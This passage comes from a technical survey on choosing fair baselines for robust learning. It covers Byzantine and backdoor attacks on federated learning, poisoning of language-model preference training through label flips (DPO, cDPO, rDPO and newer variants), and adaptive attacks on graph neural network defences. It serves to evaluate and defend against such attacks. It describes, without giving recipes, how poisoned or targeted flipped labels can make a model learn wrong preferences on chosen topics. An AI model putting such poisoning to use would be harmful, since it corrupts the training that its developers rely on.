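FoundationFL clearly beat every other method here, including the median by a large margin. The plain median also had a better worst case than GAS or FoolsGold, although GAS did better against some individual attacks. Results were similar on the harder CIFAR-10, where the worst error was 79% for the trimmed mean and 25% for FoundationFL with the trimmed mean.

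Several ablations make the result more convincing by showing that both the choice of client and the robust rule contribute to it. With no copies, the method is the median or trimmed mean. When the server used the chosen client's update alone, the error reached 91% under an attack designed for Krum, so the median or trimmed mean is needed to protect against a bad choice. When the server added the copies but took an ordinary average, random noise from malicious clients raised the error to 87%. Replacing the copies with random artificial updates also failed badly under several attacks.

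Fang and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They say that the copies reduce the variance among the updates, and report a fall from 3.39 to 0.41 under one attack. But making a third of a set identical can reduce its variance by at most a third, so most of this fall must have come from changes in the clients' own updates as training improved. Their convergence theorem also assumes that the server creates the artificial updates from clean data, whereas the method copies the update of a client who might be malicious.

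The main gap is that Fang and colleagues' baselines did not include norm clipping or the improvements to older rules that Karimireddy, He and Jaggi had proposed several years earlier. They also did not report an attack aimed at the copying step, although an attacker who knows the rule and all the updates could work out which client the server will copy.

### Failure without an attacker

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed that older robust rules can fail even when every client is honest. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in one coordinate each client's update is −1 with probability 0.6 and +4 with probability 0.4, because most examples pull the model slightly one way and a minority pull it strongly the other way. The average is

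0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 4 = +1.

With many clients, the median and Krum both return −1, so the model moves in the wrong direction every round. A trimmed mean that drops 20% from each end returns 0.67, so the model moves in the right direction but too slowly.

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed two changes. The first is momentum, where each client sends a running average of its recent updates, such as 0.9 times its previous message plus 0.1 times its new update. If the model is changing slowly, this reduces the standard deviation in the example from 2.45 to about 0.56. The messages then lie almost symmetrically around +1, so their median is close to +1.

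The other change, centred clipping, limits how far each client can move the result from a starting point, such as the previous round's result. If the starting point in the five-client example is 1.0 and the limit is 0.5, the malicious 10 counts as 1.5, and the new average is 1.18. Ordinary norm clipping measures distance from zero, so its limit must be large enough to leave honest updates intact, which also lets the attacker shift the average further.

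Momentum also helps against attacks spread over many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that malicious clients who add a small error in the same direction every round can defeat rules that consider each round separately. Momentum averages updates over many rounds, which reduces the random noise that can conceal these errors.

Averaging each client's updates over time cannot remove lasting differences between clients, however. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly adults, their updates will differ however long each one averages. To address this, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed bucketing in 2022. The server puts the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages, which differ less than the individual updates. Khan and colleagues' table lists the bucketing paper among the seven that used only MNIST, so the case for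 newer rules has some of the same weaknesses as the work its proponents criticise.

Fang and colleagues' results are independent evidence of the problem. With no attacker, the trimmed mean and median both misclassified 31% of images in a test of whether celebrities were smiling, compared with 23% for FedAvg, which has no defence. In an MNIST test where each client had images of only four digits, the error under one attack was 13% for FedAvg, 42% for the trimmed mean and 58% for the median. FoundationFL's errors were 9% and 11%.

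*GuardFed* (2025), which presents a new defence, similarly argues that rules based on the similarity of updates weaken when clients' data differ. It describes newer defences in which the server evaluates the updates instead. Some of these need clean data on the server. Fang and colleagues consider that impractical, because a server rarely knows what its clients' data look like and collecting such data may undermine privacy. Comparing a defence that has clean data with a median that has none would partly measure the value of the data.

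The cases for and against new rules overlap, because FoundationFL, momentum and bucketing all change the inputs to an aggregation rule, and each can be combined with an old rule. An informative test would compare FoundationFL with a trimmed mean or centred clipping that also uses momentum and bucketing.

### Reruns under common conditions

Results from separate papers cannot replace such a test, because the same baseline can perform very differently from one paper to another. Fang and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both tested the trimmed mean on MNIST with 20 malicious clients out of 100 and the same attack. Accuracy fell by 21 percentage points in Fang and colleagues' test but by only about two in Khan and colleagues'. Fang and colleagues trained for 2,000 rounds. Khan and colleagues, who reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds, argue that fast training gives attackers less time to do damage.

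González and colleagues complain that most results in the field come from custom code, with different assumptions and measures. Their library puts many attacks and robust rules, including centred clipping and bucketing, in one program. It tests each defence against every attack the user has chosen, records the highest accuracy reached during training under each attack, and reports the lowest. This prevents a defence from scoring well just because it stops the one attack it was designed for. The score is still somewhat generous, since accuracy may peak before an attack has done its full damage.

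*ByzFL* does not rank the defences. Its main example combines a trimmed mean with clipping and a step that mixes each update with its nearest neighbours. With ten honest clients, two malicious ones and very uneven data, this combination performed well against one attack but clearly worse against two others.

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reran many defences against backdoor attacks and found errors in earlier code. One attack program allowed poisoned images to contain impossible pixel values, and the attack became much weaker after they corrected this. Another paper had used the same data to train and test its backdoor.

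In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the server picked 10 of 100 clients in each round, and attackers controlled 10% of all clients. In a repeated attack over 300 rounds, malicious clients sent poisoned updates whenever the server picked them. In a single-round attack, they all took part once and greatly enlarged their updates. Except in the clean accuracy column, the table gives the percentage of triggered images that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted, so lower is better. RFA is a version of the geometric median. RLR reverses the direction of learning in coordinates where too few clients agree.

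| Rule | Clean accuracy | Repeated attack, fixed trigger | Repeated attack, optimised trigger (A3FL) | Single-round attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 74.8% | 58.2% | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| Median | 54.1% | 59.5% | 98.9% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 70.8% | 82.6% | 100.0% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 68.2% | 5.1% | 31.9% | 75.8% |
| Norm clipping | 73.3% | 48.9% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| RFA | 68.9% | 81.0% | 99.4% | 23.3% |
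| FoolsGold | 10.2% | 86.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RLR | 27.9% | 11.3% | 64.5% | 0.0% |

Which rule does better depends on the attack. The trimmed mean almost completely stopped the single-round attack but did worse than FedAvg against the repeated one. Krum was the best rule against the repeated attacks but one of the worst against the single-round attack, because it favours updates that are close to others and the malicious updates in that attack were close to one another. A paper that reported results for only one type of attack could make either rule look like a major advance.

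Some of the defences greatly reduced accuracy even without an attack, in tests that also appear to use CIFAR-10. RLR resisted most attacks fairly well, but a model trained with it from the start reached only 27.9% accuracy when there was no attack. FoolsGold reached 10.2%, about what random guessing would achieve with ten classes. These figures are not the models' accuracy during the attacks, because Dao and colleagues began those runs with a model already trained by FedAvg. Still, few users would accept such a large loss of accuracy on clean data. Norm clipping lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points and stopped the single-round attack, though it was little help against the others.

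Dao and colleagues also tested defences that detect and remove suspicious updates before averaging. The repeated attack with a fixed trigger succeeded 84% of the time against FLAME, 82% against BackdoorIndicator and 68% against DeepSight, compared with 58% against undefended FedAvg. It succeeded only 12% of the time against Multi-Krum, an extension of Krum that averages several updates instead of choosing one.

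Multi-Krum had a large advantage, however, because Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not have. It could therefore never raise a false alarm in a round without attackers. Its success also depended on the dataset. On FEMNIST, it caught only 26% of the malicious updates in the fixed-trigger attack, while the newer DeepSight caught 94%, although about four in ten of the updates DeepSight removed were honest.

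FLDetector again did badly. On FEMNIST, about 11% of the updates it flagged were malicious, whatever the attack. Since attackers controlled 10% of the clients, picking updates at random would have worked about as well. This agrees with what Khan and colleagues found on the same dataset with a different kind of attack.

No rule in these tests reliably stopped the strongest backdoor attack, IBA, which trains a program to generate its triggers. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 100% of the time against every rule in the table except RLR, against which it succeeded 61% of the time. Its triggers fooled the model up to 60% of the time before the attackers had sent any malicious updates, so part of its success comes from a weakness the model already had, which a rule for combining updates can't remove.

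### Ordinary averaging with few attackers

In most of these experiments, attackers control 10 or 20% of the clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, questioned whether this share is realistic for systems with very large numbers of devices. They concluded that federated learning is highly robust at realistically small shares when it uses simple defences that need little computation. FedAvg without a defence also suffered much less than earlier experiments had suggested, although attackers controlling just 0.01% of clients still did measurable harm on three datasets.

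Khan and colleagues later ran a larger test on text prediction, with about 300,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow as the clients. An attacker with 20% of the clients, or 60,000 accounts, did serious damage. With less than 5%, the attack had almost no effect on plain averaging, and below 2% they measured none. At those smaller shares, a new defence against this attack would have had little or nothing to improve on.

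Plain averaging is still unsafe. The attack in this test was designed to get past rules such as the trimmed mean and Krum, so it doesn't fully exploit a server with no protection. The server picked 50 clients per round. If 1% of all clients were malicious, about 40% of rounds would include at least one of them, and a single malicious client can shift a plain average by any amount.

In Dao and colleagues' experiments on Reddit comments and tweets, a backdoor attack with enlarged updates succeeded more than 95% of the time and remained effective for 200 rounds after it ended, while the model's ordinary performance hardly changed. But the attackers controlled 10% of the clients, or about 8,300 Reddit accounts and 66,000 Twitter accounts. Fang and colleagues likewise kept 20% of clients malicious when they increased the number of clients to 1,000, and FedAvg's error rose from 5% to as much as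 75%. Neither result shows how much harm a small group could do in a large system.

When few clients are malicious, norm clipping is a more informative baseline than FedAvg. It limits the length of each client's update to τ. If a fraction ε of a round's clients are malicious, replacing their honest updates with malicious ones can move the average by at most 2ετ. With one malicious client among 50, that is 4% of the longest permitted update. To justify its added complexity, a new defence would have to improve on this limit or deal better with small errors that build up over many rounds.

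## Which baselines are informative when language models learn from corrupted preferences?

Developers often train language models on people's preferences. A person picks the better of two answers to the same question, and the model learns from many thousands of such choices. As in dueling bandits, each label records only which option won, but the model usually learns from a fixed dataset and doesn't choose what to compare.

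One approach first trains a reward model, which learns to give preferred answers higher scores, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. If a person preferred answer a to answer b, DPO's loss for that comparison is

L(a ≻ b) = −log σ(m), where m = β × [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))].

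Here π(a) is the probability the model gives answer a, π₀(a) is the probability under the starting model, called the reference, and σ is the same function as in the dueling-bandit example. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. DPO treats σ(m) as the probability that a person prefers a, and fits the labels by maximum likelihood as if none were corrupted. It is the usual non-robust baseline in this field, and how weak it is depends largely on which labels are corrupted.

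### Random and concentrated flips

Suppose a fraction p of people prefer answer a, and each label flips at random with probability ε. The share of labels that favour a is then

(1−ε)p + ε(1−p) = ε + (1−2ε)p.

With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.68, so a is still preferred, but by a smaller margin. The order stays the same for any ε below one half. With enough data, DPO would still learn to prefer the right answers, but less strongly.

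Now suppose the same number of flips all fall on medical questions, which make up a quarter of the data. Then 80% of the labels on those questions flip, and the share that favours a becomes 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32. The model learns to prefer wrong answers on medical questions and behaves normally elsewhere. As with the yes-or-no answers in the earlier example, no single label can be extreme, so the damage depends on where the flips fall.

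Some systematic errors are no worse than random ones. Suppose annotators wrongly choose the first answer more often than they wrongly choose the second. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that if each position is equally likely to hold the better answer, this noise is equivalent to random flips at the average of the two error rates. Error rates of 30% and 10% would act like 20% random flips.

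### Two corrections that assume random flips

The two best-known robust variants of DPO are each a small change to its loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing, a standard way to make a classifier less confident:

(1−ε) L(a ≻ b) + ε L(b ≻ a).

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed robust DPO (rDPO), which subtracts the second term and rescales:

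[(1−ε) L(a ≻ b) − ε L(b ≻ a)] / (1−2ε).

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on the true labels.

If a share q of the labels favours a, a flexible model with plenty of data will learn a preference of q under DPO, ε + (1−2ε)q under cDPO and (q−ε)/(1−2ε) under rDPO. So cDPO adds the noise a second time, while rDPO removes it. The table applies these formulas to the example, where the true preference is always 0.80 and both corrections use ε = 0.2.

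| Method | Random flips, all questions | Concentrated flips, medical questions | Concentrated flips, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| cDPO | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| rDPO | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

rDPO is exactly right when the flips are random. When they are concentrated, it is further from the truth than plain DPO on every question, because it "corrects" the medical labels in the wrong direction and becomes certain about the others. cDPO is further from the truth than DPO under random flips and only slightly closer on the attacked questions. A researcher could therefore pick a baseline with "robust" in its name that is easier to beat than DPO itself.

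This is a particular risk in work on errors that depend on content. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a flip vary between comparisons and points out that cDPO and rDPO apply the same correction to every comparison. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) studies content-dependent noise, and its baselines include DPO, cDPO and rDPO. The last two were designed for a different kind of noise, so beating them is only slightly more informative than beating DPO.

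For random flips, an even simpler baseline is plain DPO with a smaller β, which researchers should at least try. In the example, the flips reduce DPO's learned m from 1.39 to 0.75, and lowering β by about 46% would restore the original preference between the two answers.

### Results with random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. A separate sentiment model scored the results from 0 to 1. After 1,000 training steps, rDPO scored 0.99, the same as the oracle, DPO trained on the unflipped labels. Plain DPO still scored 0.88, and cDPO scored 0.83. DPO's score varied during training, so rDPO's margin over it was 0.06 after 200 steps, 0.27 after 400 and 0.11 at the end.

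Label smoothing did better in the version with a reward model, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.78 for the ordinary method and 0.94 for the rDPO correction. The formulas above do not predict this because they assume unlimited data. With limited data, smoothing can also stop a model from memorising wrong labels.

Even a perfect correction cannot recover the information that label flips destroy. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, rDPO needs about 1/(1−2ε)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. This factor is 2.8 at 20% flips and 25 at 40%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that reward optimisation followed the same trend when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, but suggests that more comparisons may be needed to see it clearly.

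A simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) separates these effects. As in RCDB's setting, the true reward is a weighted sum of features. The paper's method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1 and lowers it when the fitted model strongly contradicts the label. The simulation also includes two simple robust baselines: a trimmed logistic regression that discards suspicious comparisons, and a 1988 method by John Copas that builds the flip rate into the likelihood and so limits how much any one label can add to the loss.

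| Method | Relative error, random flips | Angle error, random flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 |
| rDPO | 0.406 | 0.383 |
| Trimmed logistic regression | 0.410 | 0.383 |
| Copas | 0.385 | 0.374 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 |
| Oracle | 0.162 | 0.150 |

RW-DPO reduces DPO's relative error by 40%, but Copas's 1988 method reduces it by 39%. Angle error measures only how far the estimated coefficients are from the right direction, which determines how the model ranks answers. RW-DPO improves on DPO's angle error by about 1%, and Copas's method does slightly better. Flipped preference labels mostly shrink the estimated coefficients, and the robust methods mostly correct their size. A paper that reported only relative error against DPO would make RW-DPO look much better than DPO at learning what people prefer.

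Luo and colleagues also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons. One of the methods they tested was PLC-DPO, which Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) had introduced two months earlier. It treats each comparison as partly correct, partly flipped and partly tied, depending on how well the label agrees with the model at that point in training. A judge model compared each method's answers with those of the oracle, which was DPO trained without added flips. The table gives each method's win percentage, so 50 means it did as well as the oracle.

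| Flipped labels | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | – | – | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 43.9 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 36.6 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO's lead over DPO grows from 2.8 points to 20.6 as the flips increase, while its difference from PLC-DPO never exceeds about one point. Both methods beat the oracle even with no added flips, so part of their advantage does not come from handling those flips. They may be correcting errors already in the data. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites an estimate that 25 to 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, another popular dataset, are noisy.

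It is also unclear whether PLC-DPO wins by finding wrong labels. Luo and colleagues found that 10%, 20% and 30% of its correction fell on flipped comparisons at the three flip rates, exactly what chance would give. For RW-DPO, the shares were 26%, 43% and 51%, yet the two methods had almost the same win rate. An ablation that assigned PLC-DPO's corrections to comparisons at random would show whether it matters which labels the method corrects.

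### Results with targeted flips

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) tests several methods against random and deliberate label flips. The experiments use 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts with 30% of the labels flipped, a rate the authors call a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. To keep the problem manageable, they trained a linear model on fixed numerical representations of the text instead of a full language model.

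One attack flipped the comparisons that could influence training most, those whose two answers differ most. The targeted attack chose flips that would push the model towards the opposite of what it would learn from clean data. The new defence trims the most influential comparisons without trying to identify the flipped ones. A second version adds regularisation, a penalty for moving away from the reference. The table shows how far each method's final model was from a model trained with DPO on clean labels, so lower is better.

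| Method | No flips | Random | Most influential | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with regularisation | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with regularisation | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

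rDPO was four times closer to the clean result than DPO under random flips and almost four times further away under the targeted attack, much as the medical example suggests. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives less weight to comparisons that the model fits badly. If the model has begun to learn from the attacker's labels, the honest comparisons can be the ones that fit badly.

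On the targeted attack, Yang and colleagues' regularised method did about nine times better than rDPO and Dr. DPO. Those two baselines alone would have made it look like a large improvement over existing robust methods, but DPO with the same regularisation, an ablation that lacks only the trimming, came within 10% of it. WDPO did slightly better than both, although *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) designed it for changes in whose preferences the data represent, not for flipped labels.

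WDPO's distance hardly changed between columns, which suggests that it succeeds by learning little from any labels. Yang and colleagues' implementation of WDPO also penalises distance from the reference. The reference itself, with no preference training, is therefore a relevant baseline, but the table omits it. The paper's figures allow a rough comparison. The attacker's target is 40.3 units from the clean solution and mirrors it across the reference, so the reference must be about 20.2 units from the clean solution. Under the targeted attack, the new defence, trimming with regularisation, ended 21.2 units away and plain DPO 30.7. By this measure, not training would have been slightly better than using the new defence. The table uses Yang and colleagues' main measure, the distance between the models' predictions, which they do not report for the reference.

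Plain DPO is a much stronger baseline when the attack is small. In a further test on three datasets, the targeted attack flipped only 5% of 6,000 comparisons. DPO stayed closer to the clean result than every regularised method on all three, with distances of 0.010 to 0.015 compared with 0.023 to 0.039. The zeros for trimming in the table's first column depend on setting its assumed flip rate to zero. When the assumed rate was 30% and there were no flips, its distance was 0.018.

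### How the margins compare

The next table shows each new method's margin over different kinds of baseline. Positive numbers favour the new method, and units differ between rows. rDPO counts as a simple robust baseline here because it needs only a small change to the loss.

| New method and measure | Flips | Margin over DPO | Margin over best simple robust baseline | Margin over best other robust rival |
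|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO, reward (Chowdhury and colleagues) | 40% random | 0.11 | 0.16 (cDPO) | None tested |
| PLC-DPO, win rate (Cho and colleagues) | None added | 9.0 | 10.2 (rDPO) | 2.1 (ROPO) |
| RW-DPO, relative error (Luo and colleagues) | 10–40% random | 0.251 | 0.004 (Copas) | 0.012 (mean shift) |
| RW-DPO, relative error (Luo and colleagues) | 10–40% linked to a feature | 0.140 | 0.004 (Copas) | 0.010 (PLC-DPO) |
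| RW-DPO, win rate (Luo and colleagues) | 10–30% random | 13.4 | 8.8 (rDPO) | 0.1 (PLC-DPO) |
| Trimming with regularisation, distance (Yang and colleagues) | 30% targeted | 0.171 | 0.012 (regularised DPO) | −0.015 (WDPO) |
| Trimming with regularisation, distance (Yang and colleagues) | 30% random | −0.051 | −0.082 (rDPO) | −0.010 (Dr. DPO) |

ROPO combines a noise-aware loss with repeated filtering of the data, and the mean-shift method gives each comparison its own correction term. The PLC-DPO row averages 21 results from three language models. Over a larger set of 57 results, Cho and colleagues report that PLC-DPO has a mean win rate of 60.5% against DPO, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

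The difference between a robust baseline's column and the DPO column is that baseline's lead over DPO. In Luo and colleagues' language-model test, PLC-DPO accounted for 13.3 points of RW-DPO's 13.4-point lead in win rate over DPO, so RW-DPO added almost nothing. In their simulations with random flips, Copas's method achieved about 98% of the gain. The remaining 0.004 is probably real, since RW-DPO led every other method by at least 4.9 standard errors, but few users would notice it.

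The difference is negative in the first two rows because the simple robust baselines did worse than DPO. Across Cho and colleagues' 21 results, cDPO averaged 46.1% against DPO, rDPO averaged 48.7%, and ROPO averaged 56.9%. A paper that compared its method only with DPO, cDPO and rDPO could therefore claim to beat two robust methods without comparing it with any baseline stronger than DPO.

### Reruns by rival teams

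No team without a method of its own seems to have compared these robust variants. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* comes closest, but it tests DPO and two other ordinary losses as random noise increases. Accuracy held up at higher noise rates when the preferred and rejected answers were easier to tell apart, so plain DPO may be hard to beat on such data.

Reruns by teams with competing methods provide a partial check. Luo et al. and Yang et al. both confirmed that rDPO beats DPO under random flips. Luo et al. also confirmed that PLC-DPO beats DPO, but they used its inventors' benchmark and code, so any flaw in those would affect both papers.

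Other rankings vary more between studies. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline caused by random flips in safety data, and that Dr. DPO was the strongest baseline. But cDPO made the decline steeper in Luo and colleagues' test, and Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO under Yang and colleagues' random flips. The studies used different tasks, models and settings, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the disagreement.

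A baseline can be mislabeled. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints the cDPO loss, with a plus sign between the two terms, and calls it rDPO. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the paper's "rDPO" results are for cDPO, which is label smoothing.

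## Is every method attacked equally hard?

A paper can include every baseline a reader would want and still favour its own method through the choice of attack. In the federated-learning experiments, Fang and colleagues tested Krum against an attack designed to defeat it, but reported no attack aimed at the copying step in their own method, FoundationFL. A good score for the new method may then only mean that nobody has tried to defeat it yet.

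### Three ways to choose the attacks

The simplest design uses one fixed attack for all methods, so each gets the same corrupted data. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but somebody designed the attack with a particular method in mind, and that method's performance will tend to drop the most. Researchers can instead adapt an attack to each method, or run every method against a common set of attacks and keep its worst result.

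The next table gives invented accuracy figures for three classifiers under three attacks, all limited to the same number of changes.

| Method | Attack designed against the ordinary method | Attack designed against the older defence | Attack designed against the new defence | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 50% | 62% | 66% | 59% | 50% |
| Older defence | 72% | 58% | 70% | 67% | 58% |
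| New defence | 78% | 76% | 44% | 66% | 44% |

If the experiment uses only the attack designed against the older defence, the new defence comes first, 18 points ahead of the older one. When each method is tested with the attack designed against it, the new defence comes last, below the method with no protection, but this reversal is barely visible in the averages.

Taking the worst result over a common set of attacks does not help if the set lacks one designed for the new method. Without the third attack, the worst results would be 50%, 58% and 76%, and the new defence would again lead the older one by 18 points. Testing every method against all the adapted attacks is safer than testing each against only its own, because an adapted attack may fail, and one meant for another method may then do more damage.

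Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result separately for each input. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 30 of 100 images. Its accuracy is 70% under either attack, but if the two groups of images don't overlap, an attacker who can choose between the attacks for each image reduces it to 40%. Taking the worst result for each input works when the attacker alters inputs to a finished classifier. An adversary who corrupts training data has to settle on one corrupted dataset, so evaluators have to take the worst result over whole datasets.

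### Re-testing defences for graph neural networks

A graph neural network classifies items using the links between them. In a citation network, the items (called nodes) are papers, the links (called edges) are citations, and the task is to predict each paper's subject. The standard model is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which repeatedly averages the features of neighbouring papers, such as the words they contain. An attacker who adds false citations therefore distorts these averages. The false citations can be added before the model trains on the graph (poisoning) or afterwards (evasion).

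Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack. Researchers usually designed an attack against an ordinary GCN and then tested their defence on the altered graph. The GCN was therefore the only method in the comparison that faced an attack designed for it, which exaggerated every defence's advantage over it.

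Mujkanovic and colleagues picked seven defences, most of them highly cited, before running any experiments. Some remove or discount suspicious edges, one changes the training, and one replaces the average with an approximate median. The attacker knew everything about each model, including its defence, and could add or remove a limited number of edges. For each limit, the researchers kept the strongest attack they had found, even if it was designed for another defence.

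They summarised each defence's accuracy over a range of limits in a single score. For attacks on the whole test set, a score of zero means doing no better than a simple network that ignores the edges, since a user could always discard a spoiled graph. On average, the scores were 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under the usual kind. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust. Two kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their inventors had reported. Another defence, SVD-GCN, fell below 24% accuracy on the Cora ML citation network when the attacker changed 2% of the edges.

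The non-robust baseline exposed the problem here. Comparing the seven defences only with one another would still have produced a winner, which readers might have mistaken for progress. Failing to beat an ordinary method under attack is strong evidence against a defence, even though beating one is only weak evidence that the defence works.

*GPromptShield* (2026), which presents a newer defence, explains why so many defences fail. Most look for a property that separates false edges from real ones, such as a large difference between the two nodes an edge links. An attacker who knows which property a defence relies on can avoid it. Mujkanovic and colleagues add that designers often identify the property by studying the edges from a single attack.

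### Three baselines, three margins

In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) ran adaptive attacks on a larger group of defences, including their own, RUNG. The table shows accuracy on papers in Cora ML that the attacker targeted individually. The column headings give the number of edges the attacker could change, as a percentage of the target's original edges.

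| Method | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7% | 40.7% | 12.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| ProGNN | 84.7% | 47.3% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| GNNGuard | 82.7% | 44.0% | 30.7% | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| SoftMedian | 80.0% | 72.7% | 62.7% | 46.7% | 8.7% |
| RUNG | 84.0% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 69.3% |
| Network that ignores edges | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |

At a limit of 50%, RUNG beats the GCN by 61 points, SoftMedian by 10, and the network that ignores edges by 0.1. The GCN and that network are both baselines without a defence, but the network doesn't use the data that the attacker can change. RUNG's advantage over it is larger when the attacker targets the whole test set at once. With 20% of all edges changed, RUNG's accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 69.5% for SoftMedian, 65.0% for the network that ignores edges and 60.9% for the GCN.

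SoftMedian and RUNG differ much as the median and the Tukey estimator do. RUNG gives an edge the weight

max(0, 1/y − 1/γ),

where y measures how much the features of its two nodes differ and γ is a cut-off. If γ = 3, the weight is 0.67 at y = 1, 0.17 at y = 2 and zero from y = 3 onwards. Estimators that ignore distant points do very well against distant outliers, so a fixed attack that linked very different papers would have flattered RUNG. The adaptive attacks did move to edges with small differences, where each false edge does less harm, and RUNG still held up. This makes its result much more convincing than a win under a fixed attack.

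But Hou and colleagues designed the attack on RUNG themselves, so the result also depends on how good their attack was. They left another defence, ElasticGNN, out of their main tables because it was unclear how to adapt an attack to it. This was better than reporting an inflated score from a weaker attack, but the main comparison was missing a serious competitor.

### Graph robustness in 2026

Adaptive attacks are still not routine in this field. *GPromptShield*, from November 2026, calls them a "proposed" standard. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, covers seven attacks and eight defences in more than 453,000 training runs, but mostly uses attacks designed against a fixed stand-in model. Ngo and colleagues left out fully adaptive attacks to study practical settings in which neither side knows the other's method.

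GNNGuard was the best defence on their three citation networks. When the attacker could change one edge after training, the strongest attack on the Cora network misled the GCN on 32% of the targeted nodes and GNNGuard on 8%. In Hou and colleagues' adaptive test, GNNGuard's accuracy was 3 points above the GCN's at the smallest limit. The two studies used different targets and limits, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole difference. The adaptive test also measures how well a defence works against an attacker who knows about it, so a user whose attackers will never learn which defence is in place may reasonably care more about the first result.

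One of Ngo and colleagues' results suggests that the fixed attacks were poorly suited to the defences. Their tests included a deliberately naive attack that uses no model. It ranked last of the seven attacks against ordinary models on the citation networks, but it was the strongest against defended models in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. The sophisticated attacks seem to have lost much of their advantage once the target no longer resembled the stand-in. However, Ngo and colleagues also aimed one standard attack directly at the defended models and found little difference, though a more specialised attack might have done better.

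On another dataset, Chameleon, GNNGuard removed every edge from the graph, so no attack on the edges succeeded. The benchmark counts attacks only on nodes that the model classified correctly beforehand, so a method can score perfectly even if it has lost much of its accuracy on clean data.

*Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) introduces RTA, which looks for relevant nodes beyond a node's own neighbours. RTA clearly beat ordinary networks and a median-based defence on four graphs under SGA, an attack on edges. This is unsurprising because RTA relies less on the edges, and a network that ignores them would be an informative baseline. The comparison also leaves out accuracy without an attack.

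In *RGDM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) add artificial nodes and edges to the training graph. They keep the classifier fixed and measure how their method changes its performance, including under adaptive attacks. The gains over a strong existing defence were consistent but modest. In *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) tried to harden models built for many kinds of graph. These attempts failed against an adaptive attacker, although they could still detect the attacked inputs in some models.

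### The earlier lesson from image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers had the same problem earlier. In the attacks they study, someone makes small changes to an image so that an already trained classifier mislabels it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how adaptive attacks defeated ten methods for detecting such images, and then seven of nine defences from a leading conference in 2018.

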